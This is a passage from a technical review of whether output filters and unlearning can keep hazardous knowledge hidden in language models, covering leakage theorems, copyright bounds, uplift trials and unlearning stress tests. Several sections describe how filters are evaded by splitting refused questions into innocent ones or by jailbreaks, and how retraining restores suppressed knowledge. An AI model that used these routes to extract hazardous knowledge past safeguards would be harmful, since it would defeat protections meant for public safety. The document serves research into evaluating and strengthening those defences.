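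The limit also applies to an average, so individual leaks can be large. With 50 questions, the chance of getting at least one real answer is about 18%, and a questioner who gets one may learn the full 0.5 nats. The average across many questioners would stay within the budget, but if the fact is hazardous, the provider may care more about the few who succeed.

Honest users lose just as much. If refusals are worth nothing to them, the expected value of asking a question falls to *t* times what it was, or 0.4% of it in the example. The provider would want to filter only the questions that bear on the secret, but these can be hard to recognise, as with the two payroll totals, which both looked harmless.

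A more general theorem applies to any filter that meets the standard. It considers an honest user who wants to learn about some topic, and limits what one answer can teach that user to

ε + *H* + *J*.

*H* is the uncertainty about the topic that someone who knew the forbidden fact would still have, and *J* is how much the answer strengthens the questioner's belief in permitted conclusions. The limit uses the forbidden question and starting belief that make *H* + *J* smallest.

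Suppose the forbidden fact is the new hire's salary. A user who wants to know about the company's parking rules loses nothing under this theorem, because the salary says nothing about parking and *H* is large. If the user instead wants to know whether the new hire earns more than the legal minimum, *H* is zero because the salary would answer the question, and the user can learn almost nothing unless *J* is large. Much hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science in this way, so people working closest to the restricted subject would lose the most. The theorem gives only an upper limit on usefulness, so an actual filter may be even less useful.

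### Who could choose the starting beliefs

All these figures depend on Φ. In the example, one answer could leak at most 0.5 nats. If an answer could take someone from 25% confidence in the truth to certainty, it would leak 1.39 nats, and the system could answer only 0.14% of the time. For someone who started at 1%, the figures would be 4.6 nats and 0.04%. The possible leak grows without limit as the questioner's starting confidence in the truth approaches zero, so the provider has to exclude some beliefs or refuse every question.

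Φ can't cover all outside knowledge either. Someone who has heard the remark about Terry Gross can learn the secret from one harmless average, and Dwork and Naor proved that such a remark exists for any useful source of answers.

It isn't obvious who could make this choice. The provider knows what it wants to hide but not what each user has read. Subject experts could estimate what a typical novice or graduate student believes, but they would have to do this for every restricted question and revise the estimates as knowledge spread. In their experiments, Glukhov and colleagues used a second language model as the questioner and read its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to each multiple-choice option. This method measures the beliefs of one questioner, but a guarantee has to cover all possible questioners, including several who pool what they know.

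Differential privacy doesn't need to account for the questioner's prior beliefs because it protects only individual records. Glukhov and colleagues protect the fact itself, so they have to make assumptions about the questioner.

### A limit on each output, from copyright

Copyright researchers have also tried limiting what each output reveals, and their experience shows what can go wrong. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to ensure that a model trained on a protected work *C* would be unlikely to reproduce it. They compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to *C*. A model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every output *y* and every protected work,

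Pr[model produces *y* from *x*] ≤ 2^*k* × Pr[safe model produces *y* from *x*].

If the safe model had a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing something like *C* by accident, a model with *k* = 10 would have at most a one in 2⁹⁰ chance.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The final model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. Suppose each of the two models outputs a different memorised poem half the time and never outputs the other's poem. The smaller probability for each poem is then 0, so the final model never outputs either poem.

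Another method, an output filter, draws an answer from an ordinary model trained on everything. If that model was more than 2^*k* times as likely as a safe model to give the answer, the filter discards it and draws again. Vyas and colleagues note that the weights could contain the whole training set without breaking their rule, as long as the outputs never resembled the protected works. A provider that filters its model's answers relies on the same separation between weights and outputs.

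*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that this limit does not hold over many prompts. For any *k* above zero, some model satisfies the definition and still lets a user rebuild the entire training set with more than 99% probability. The safe model in the proof outputs only random coin tosses, so it contains no protected work.

With *k* = 10, a model can return ten bits of the training data per prompt. Ten coin tosses would match those bits one time in 2¹⁰, so returning them is just within the limit. Extracting a file of 10,000 bits this way takes 1,000 prompts. With *k* = 0.1, a model can return a single bit that is right 53.6% of the time, and the user can repeat the prompt and take the majority answer. The number of prompts needed grows only polynomially as *k* shrinks, and the user can choose them all in advance.

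The theorem shows that the definition of near access-freeness can't by itself rule out complete reconstruction, so anyone relying on a limit per answer needs a separate argument about what happens over many answers. Cohen designed the model to make that point and says that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

Cohen's alternative considers everything a user does with the model, from the first prompt to the finished work. It asks how likely the same user would have been to copy a work if the developer had removed that work, and everything derived from it, before training. Cohen proves that training with differential privacy keeps the real risk close to that hypothetical one. If the training data draw on *N* protected works and the hypothetical risk is at most β, the real risk is at most

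(*e*^ε *N* + 1)β + *N*δ.

With a million works, ε = 1, δ = 0 and β = 2⁻⁵⁰, that is about one in 400 million, however many prompts the user sends.

The theorem requires that at most one training item derives from each protected work. The data could include the cover of the album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. Cohen agrees with critics that nobody can realistically clean enough data to this standard to train a large general model. The theorem needs the one-item limit because differential privacy protects single items, which is also why it failed to hide the pay scale that appeared in 100 documents.

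Preventing copyright infringement is easier than hiding knowledge in two ways. First, Vyas and colleagues observe that a leak of a few bits is unlikely to infringe copyright but can seriously violate someone's privacy. A secret such as a pay band may be only two bits long. Second, copyright protects only the way an author expresses an idea, whereas a provider hiding hazardous knowledge has to block the idea itself, however it is worded.

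### A game with an adaptive questioner

A formal model of filtered answers needs a questioner who can adapt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a game with such a questioner. The secret is in the language model's context, the text it reads while answering, such as a user's private files, rather than in its weights. But the definition of the game doesn't depend on how the model came to hold the secret.

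A challenger secretly picks a model and a context. The questioner wants to know whether a statement about the context is true, such as that Ana received a bonus. For *k* rounds, the questioner chooses a prompt from a permitted set, reads the response, and may use it to choose the next prompt. The questioner then guesses true or false and wins if the guess is right. About log₂ *m* such yes-or-no statements are enough to learn a value with *m* possibilities.

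Before the game, the questioner can study the same model with invented secrets and estimate how likely each response is when the statement is true and when it is false. During the game, the questioner multiplies the likelihoods of all the responses for each case and picks the case with the larger product. If each response is 1.2 times as likely when Ana received a bonus as when she didn't, one response raises the questioner's belief that she received one from 50% to only about 55%, but 20 responses raise it to 97.5%, even if none of them mentions Ana.

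Multiplying is exact only if the responses are independent once we know whether the statement is true. Responses based on the same files may be related in other ways, as the two payroll totals were, and a questioner who took that into account could do better than the strategy Fairoze and colleagues call optimal.

In tests of eight commercial models, all eight refused direct requests for short secret numbers, but most leaked information about them through ordinary answers. Two of the models leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits. The method works only if the questioner knows which model is in use and how long the secret is, and if the model has an instruction that singles out the value to protect. A real questioner might not meet these conditions. The secrets were random digits, so the results don't show how readily free-text secrets would leak.

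Fairoze and colleagues conclude that refusals and output filters are not enough, and that a defence would have to make each response almost equally likely whatever the secret is. This requirement resembles differential privacy, with the secret in place of a person's record, and leakage adds up over repeated questions in the same way. Even if no response were more than *e*^0.1 (about 1.1) times as likely under one value of the secret as under another, 20 responses could raise a questioner's confidence in one value from 50% to 88%. The provider would therefore also have to limit the number of questions or make the responses depend even less on the secret.

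If a secret has a limited set of known values, as a four-digit code does, a developer could train a model towards responses that don't depend on the secret by checking that it produces every value equally often. Nobody can list all the possible values of a secret in ordinary language, and Fairoze and colleagues say it is unclear how to train a model to meet the condition in that case.

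## Whether a language model behaves like a queried database

The reconstruction theorems concern a list of secret bits, one for each person in a database. A language model's knowledge isn't a list, and its users rarely want bits from it. The theorems also depend on assumptions that usually hold for a database but may not hold for a model.

| Assumption in the proofs | Does it hold for a model's knowledge? | Who gains where it fails |
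|---|---|---|
| The secret is fixed and its size is known | Only for short facts with a known set of possible values | Mostly the provider |
| Questions have a known form | No, users can ask anything in ordinary language | The questioner |
| Most answers have only a small error | Often, but some answers are confidently wrong | The provider |
| The questioner can ask as many questions as necessary | Largely, since people can open more accounts | The provider, if it can link the accounts |
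| The questioner can check the result | For a password, yes, but rarely for a practical procedure | The provider |

A database of 1,000 employees with one secret bit each holds 1,000 secret bits. That number determines how many questions the attack needs and how many mistakes will remain at the end. Short facts in a model can work the same way. If a company has only five pay bands, each answer about the new hire can rule some out until one is left. But nobody can count the bits in knowing how to run a payroll department, so nobody can tell when a questioner has recovered most of them. This mostly helps the provider, because no theorem can then guarantee that the questioner will succeed. But the provider also can't calculate how many answers would be safe.

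In the proofs, every question asks for a count. No comparable theorem exists for questions in ordinary language, but being free to ask anything gives the questioner a practical advantage. The payroll colleague could ask only for totals and had to find the right pair of them, while a chatbot user can ask for a fact, then for the reasoning behind it, then for help with whatever was unclear. A database designer can limit users to a few safer kinds of question, but a chatbot limited in this way would no longer be general-purpose.

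A model's answers are often exact, which is worse for the provider than a noisy count. But the theorems treat the stored record as the truth, and what a model has learned can be false. Suppose a model learned from an old web page that a company's top pay band starts at 90,000, but it now starts at 100,000. Someone who asks in a hundred different ways may average out the random noise and reconstruct exactly what the model learned, but still have the wrong figure.

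Providers can limit the number of questions from each account. This would hinder someone rebuilding a database of a million people, since even the most efficient attack requires as many questions as there are people. But someone who wants one fact from a model may need only a handful of answers.

The last assumption may matter most. Dinur and Nissim's questioner never sees the true record but doesn't need to, because any list that fits all the answers must be close to it. Answers in ordinary language can't be checked this way, because they can be consistent with each other and still wrong. Some facts can be tested directly, since anyone can try a password and a programmer can run a piece of code, but testing a laboratory procedure means carrying it out, which takes equipment, skill and time.

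### Connected facts and outside help

In one respect, the database analogy understates how hard it is for the provider to hide knowledge. The theorems cover independent secrets, such as coin tosses, where knowing Ana's bit doesn't help a questioner guess Ben's. Most knowledge is more connected. A family tree of one ancestor and 19 descendants contains 190 pairs of relatives, but a questioner who learns the 19 links between parent and child can normally work out how the other 171 pairs are related.

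The questioner can also get missing parts elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues compare model providers to organisations that once removed names from their data and assumed that this made people anonymous. Outsiders could still use other sources to identify individuals from unusual combinations of details. A chatbot user can similarly consult textbooks and rival models, some of which have no safeguards. Another model can also suggest how the answers fit together, which the payroll colleague had to work out alone.

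Glukhov and colleagues measured this in 2024 by having a small model question a larger, filtered one. They used biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that the filter, an open classifier named Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe when asked directly. The small model asked more innocent related questions instead, and the researchers compared the small model's confidence in the right option before and after. They also ran a standard jailbreak for comparison. The leakage figures use the formula from the first section. Each attempt typically took six exchanges.

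| Small model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attempt (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, decomposed questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Llama 8B, decomposed questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

With natural logarithms, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to a questioner's confidence in the right option rising from 25% to about 81%, and a leakage of 0.38 to it rising from 25% to about 52%. The filter flagged decomposed questions in at most about 6% of exchanges.

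These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The small model only had to choose among the answer options it was given. The filter was also much simpler than those used on current commercial models, and WMDP is dated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests no longer provide any information about what new models can do.

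Another problem with testing a filter on WMDP is that a model may answer the questions directly, in which case getting the answers indirectly proves little. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that two versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025 answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing. The researchers therefore generated 4,800 harder candidates, but only 50 biology questions met their three criteria: weak models got them wrong, a safety-trained model refused them, and several strong but willing models gave the same answer.

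They define uplift as

Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the share of questions that the questioner gets right with a strong model's help and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model gets right alone. On these questions the weak model did little better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the seven strong models. Where there were several versions of a method, it gives the best.

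| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

If guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, as on WMDP, the uplift from GPT-5 was about 25 percentage points. Decomposed questions had the clearest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, which answered the fewest questions when asked directly and 48.3% of the smaller questions. A jailbreak worked better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the original questions. The GPT-5 results fit the earlier point that resisting jailbreaks does little to prevent inference.

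These gains might be smaller on typical questions, because Brown and colleagues deliberately selected questions that weak models fail and strong models can answer, which left plenty of room for uplift. They also had no independent answer key. They counted an answer as correct if the strong models agreed on it, so a mistake that those models all shared would have counted as a success. Still, the experiment shows that refusing to answer a question often failed to protect the answer, even from a questioner that knew very little about the subject.

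### Knowing what to ask

In another respect, the analogy makes the questioner's job look too easy. A database attacker can choose groups to query at random, but a person who wants to learn a procedure has to know which parts are missing, ask about each one and recognise a bad answer.

In a reconstruction attack on a database, the questioner can use extra answers to correct errors in earlier ones, so accuracy improves with more questions. But when someone asks a language model for the steps of a ten-step procedure, one wrong answer can spoil the rest. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Someone who could spot each mistake and ask once more, with the same chance of success, would get all ten right about 90% of the time.

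Decomposing a question can lose information even when the individual answers are correct. The strong model was willing to answer the ordinary WMDP questions, and Brown and colleagues found that asking these in pieces gave lower accuracy than asking them directly. Decomposition helped only because it got around refusals.

Models did the questioning in both of those experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 57 biology novices working on problems they could solve at a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy with models was about three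 and a half times as high. Of the participants with models, 89.6% showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

This large effect supports the view that a model can supply expertise a novice lacks. But the models often did better without the novices. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Even when these participants said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. They often failed to elicit the models' knowledge or to trust it.

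On one task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper that the task came from, and access to models made no clear difference. The group without models scored 58%, compared with 53% for the group with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of a model's usual benefit comes from finding the right source. This explanation is tentative because some models refused to help and the instructions to participants left out a required section. If it is right, a filter protects less when the missing information is already published and the questioner knows where to look.

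Even the newest models have difficulty choosing what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and each met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The benchmark comes from a company that works in this area, and its criteria reflect what each laboratory did, which may not have been the only good choice. Still, a questioner who relies on a model to plan the questions will have the same difficulty choosing what to ask next.

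### A trial in a real laboratory

Tasks done on a computer do not test manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on steps in virus research. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

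The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did no better even though the classifiers were off, which meant they had less need to piece together permitted answers than users of a filtered model would have.

The result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results also suggested a smaller benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also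 did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the people and models in the trial. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

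Participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

Wrong answers mattered a good deal in the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, November 2026) is a new analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It examined a step that required choosing materials but no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with models as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt, and 29 of those also chose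 a method that could work.

Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the hands-on part may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. But the 29 may have been the most able participants, in which case the others would have done worse even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The errors that held novices back in 2025 are therefore poor protection for a provider. Lack of manual skill may remain an obstacle for longer, although better advice can make up for some of it.

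### Evidence from newer models

Laboratory trials can't easily keep up with the models. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a note by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* also acknowledges that it is unclear whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. A trial leaves out the work of obtaining equipment, but it also limits how long people can study and whom they can ask.

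The more recent trials have tested written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who planned with ordinary internet search and novices who also had a model that Amazon was testing before release. A third group planned without the model and then revised with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model contained expert-quality instructions in all four fields tested, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological field. A model can evidently give excellent instructions without adding much to what a novice could have found elsewhere.

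Reflection AI concluded from its small trial of Beam and Kimi K3 that neither model gave novices material help. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much either model added. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, finds the evidence mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The results from Zhang's and Hong's groups fit that pattern, though the two studies also differed in their tasks and participants. A filter may therefore have more to protect in computer security, where the whole job can be digital and the questioner can test each part by running it.

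### Theorems, analogies and measurements

Some of the database mathematics applies unchanged to language models. If a company connects a model to its payroll file and lets staff ask for counts, the model is a new way to query a database. Dinur and Nissim's theorems then apply to its answers if the errors are small enough. The argument that 17 yes-or-no answers can identify a salary also holds for any system that answers truthfully. So does Cohen's proof that a limit on each output need not limit what many outputs reveal. Glukhov and colleagues wrote their composition theorem for language models, though its assumptions are narrow.

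These results show that checking answers one at a time can't guarantee secrecy in general. They don't show how likely a particular person is to learn a particular thing.

The broader claim that enough permitted answers will reveal most of what a model knows about a hazardous subject rests only on an analogy with a queried database. No theorem supports it, because the knowledge has no agreed size and the answers have no guaranteed accuracy. The √*n* threshold for noise doesn't apply either, because a model has no equivalent of *n*, so the threshold can't show that a provider's filter is safe or that it must fail.

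Existing experiments only partly show how much a filter withholds from real people. Brown and colleagues tested safeguards without human questioners. Hong and colleagues tested people with the classifiers off, and Zhang and colleagues tested people with ordinary safeguards but had no comparison group without them. A trial could give one group a current model with its filter, a second group the same model without the filter, and a third only the internet. Comparing the second and third groups would measure how much the model adds, and comparing the first and second would measure how much of that the filter removes.

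## Taking knowledge out of the weights

An output filter leaves the hidden knowledge in the model, so the provider has to control every answer that might reveal part of it. If the model didn't contain the knowledge, no series of answers could reveal it, no matter who asked or how many accounts they used.

Information theory makes this exact. As in the first section, let *Y* be the correct answer and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Suppose a questioner with no other information about *Y* asks *k* questions, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, and receives the answers *A*₁ to *A*ₖ. The model computes these from its weights and the questions, so

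*I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*).

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation can add information its inputs lacked. If the right-hand side is zero, the answers leak nothing, no matter how many questions are asked. The provider wouldn't need to set a leakage budget, record past questions or link accounts.

Removing a fact completely from a model's weights is hard, partly because the model must also lose any other facts that imply it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, reviews three families of unlearning method and concludes that none meets even the weaker standard of matching a model retrained without the unwanted material.

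### Training a model to forget

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error, known as the loss. Gradient ascent does the reverse with passages that the developer wants the model to forget. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, write each step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η∇*L*(θₜ),

where *L* is the loss on the unwanted passages, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

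Suppose a model has learned that a new hire earns 51,000. Each unlearning step makes the model less likely to finish the sentence "The new hire earns" with "51,000". But the formula doesn't protect what the model has learned about other employees, so developers usually add ordinary training on material they want to keep.

Reversing the sign doesn't undo the original training either. The survey finds that gradient ascent takes the weights along a new path and leaves most of the underlying knowledge intact. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure* offers an explanation. Some weights promote the unwanted answer, while others oppose it or do nothing. Unlearning tends to turn the inactive weights into suppressors and leave the promoters in place. In the payroll model, the weights that produce "51,000" would survive, and other weights would counteract them. Later training on something else could upset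 this balance and bring the salary back. The paper's method therefore holds in place the weights that didn't initially promote the answer, so that unlearning has to change the ones that did.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from the creators of WMDP, targets the model's activations instead of its answers. It uses a set of passages to forget, a set to retain and a frozen copy of the original model. When the model reads a passage from the first set, training pushes its activations towards a random direction. When it reads one from the second, training keeps its activations close to those of the frozen copy. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give the two losses, each averaged over its set of passages, as

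*L*(forget) = Σₜ ‖*M*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

*L*(retain) = Σₜ ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖².

Here *M*(*t*) is the activations at token *t*, *M*₀(*t*) is those of the frozen copy, *u* is the random direction and *c* is how far to push. Training minimises *L*(forget) + α*L*(retain), so a larger α protects more of the model's general ability but makes it forget less. *Position* classifies RMU as obfuscation because RMU makes the model unreliable on a subject instead of making it resemble a model that never studied it.

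One version of Li and colleagues' WMDP paper describes a closely related method called CUT, which pushes the model's activations towards those of a novice. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

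Such results don't transfer reliably to other models. Atil and colleagues applied RMU to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and used a score that rises with both forgetting and retained ability. Only one model clearly scored higher than its untreated version. The best value of α varied a great deal between models.

### Leaving the material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* tried to keep models from ever learning the material by filtering their training text. It trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the text for some of them. A program first searched every document for specialised biology terms, and about 92% of documents in the main training set passed this check. The strictest filter dropped all the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and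 kept those it judged harmless. This review took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

The unfiltered model could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models scored lower, and they did no better than chance when each possible answer was presented separately so that they couldn't compare the options. Filtering did not measurably reduce general ability. The filtered models also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps. This was more than ten times the training that earlier safeguards had withstood, though the researchers acknowledge that it is still a modest amount.

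They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text, but this was not convincingly better than filtering alone. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language.

Dropping whole documents is imprecise, because a few sentences can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. In one version of the method, the model still reads the medical words but never learns to predict them, while in the other,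 a placeholder replaces them.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When placeholders replaced the filtered text, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure seems to rest partly on extrapolation, because the computation used to train the models varied by a factor of only about 100. But both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the effect of filtering grew with model size.

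A model that knows no medicine still has to respond sensibly to medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The placeholder model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered one, but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Token filtering probably made the task easy because the model only had to recognise unfamiliar words. Filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a provider couldn't easily set different rules for different parts of a removed subject.

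### Weights that a developer can delete

Any filter on training data will miss some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to limit the harm by confining knowledge of the unwanted subject to a small set of reserved weights. Documents labelled as unwanted can change only those weights. The developer switches off the reserved weights when the model trains on clearly safe documents, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Uncertain documents can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

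The method tolerates labelling mistakes because the reserved weights come to specialise in the unwanted subject, so an unlabelled document on that subject still changes mostly those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Ordinary data filtering lost much of its effect when even a little Spanish went unlabelled, while the effect of their method declined more slowly.

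They then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general ability, their model contained less of this knowledge than models trained on filtered text. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Developers would have to plan for this before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to already-trained mixture-of-experts models, a common type in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". The method moves the unwanted knowledge into added experts and then deletes them. Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points on WMDP's biology questions, which a clean-up step then removed. Knowledge is evidently harder to confine once a model has learned it than during learning.

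The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments has 6.9 billion weights, while Beam has 501.3 billion. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each document that a filter misses. Experiments at this scale can't show which effect would be stronger in a leading commercial model.

### Telling removal from suppression

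A low score right after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) asked models WMDP questions directly, then tried various ways to draw out the answers and recorded the highest score. For each field, they also wrote 100 safe questions on topics close to the unwanted ones. The table gives some of their biology results as percentages of correct answers. The simNPO method trains a model to give unwanted answers a lower probability.

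| Model and method | Asked directly | Highest under pressure | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untreated | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, simNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| Zephyr-7B, untreated | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |

On direct questions, simNPO and RMU look equally good for Llama-3-8B. Under pressure, the simNPO model regained about four-fifths of the score it had lost, while the RMU model stayed near chance. RMU's apparent robustness may be partly due to general damage, since the model's MMLU score had fallen by a third.

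Researchers can also look for remaining knowledge inside the model. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answers from the activations of models treated with CUT, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. That is encouraging, but a simple classifier can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

Further training is a harder test, and it often restores the knowledge. In the tests for *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 37.6% on WMDP biology after gradient ascent and 52.4% after retraining. With the paper's own method, retraining raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, only from 30.9% to 31.5%.

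Recovered knowledge can be hard to interpret because retraining on a subject would teach it to any model, so the most useful comparison is with a model that never learned it. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did. The strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens, as did the model with deleted weights. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million, so it must have kept something that made relearning faster.

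Rathi and Radford found a similar gap for their placeholder method, which took 13 times as much retraining to undo as RMU. Undoing whole-document filtering took only 1.5 times as much as undoing RMU, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reported. The two studies used different subjects, models and unlearning methods, so it isn't clear how well document filtering generally resists retraining.

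*Deep Ignorance* also provides more direct evidence of suppression. The researchers retrained models on general encyclopedia articles unrelated to the removed biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, redirects activations. The articles can hardly have taught the models the removed biology, so it must still have been in the weights. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores.

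In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) describes a method that gave very different results on two tests. It records the model's activations on benign questions and finds the main directions they occupy. It then permits only changes to the weights that have no effect along those directions. If *P* strips those directions out of the activations *h*, a change Δ*W* becomes Δ*WP*, and

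Δ*WPh* = 0

for any benign *h* that lies entirely within them. On the model Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with harmful open-ended requests fell from 17.92% to 1.54%, a drop of 91.4%. Accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions barely moved, from 49.32% to 48.01%. Like Reflection AI's test of Beam, this one left little room for refusals, so the knowledge was evidently still there.

Ronchetti agrees that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. Results from SmolLM3-3B support this: that model almost never refused harmful requests to begin with, and the method made almost no difference to it. Ronchetti also reports that retraining Qwen3.5-4B restored none of the lost accuracy, but the model had lost only about one percentage point.

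How much the distinction between suppression and removal matters depends on who has the weights. Users of a hosted chatbot can't normally alter its weights, so suppression that survived every possible question would protect the provider as well as removal would. Nobody can test every question, though, and retraining can expose knowledge that a tester's questions missed. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model such as Beam. The cyber-defence survey concludes that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, but that suppression can be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text.

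### Damage to nearby knowledge

RMU hardly changed Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, but the model's accuracy on safe questions about nearby topics fell from 98% to 47%. MMLU averages over 57 subjects, so the score can change little even when one or two of them are seriously damaged. Diamant and colleagues had a language model write the nearby questions, and a human expert checked only those on computer security. The biology figures are therefore less certain, though they are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that CUT preserved knowledge of college biology but removed knowledge of introductory virology.

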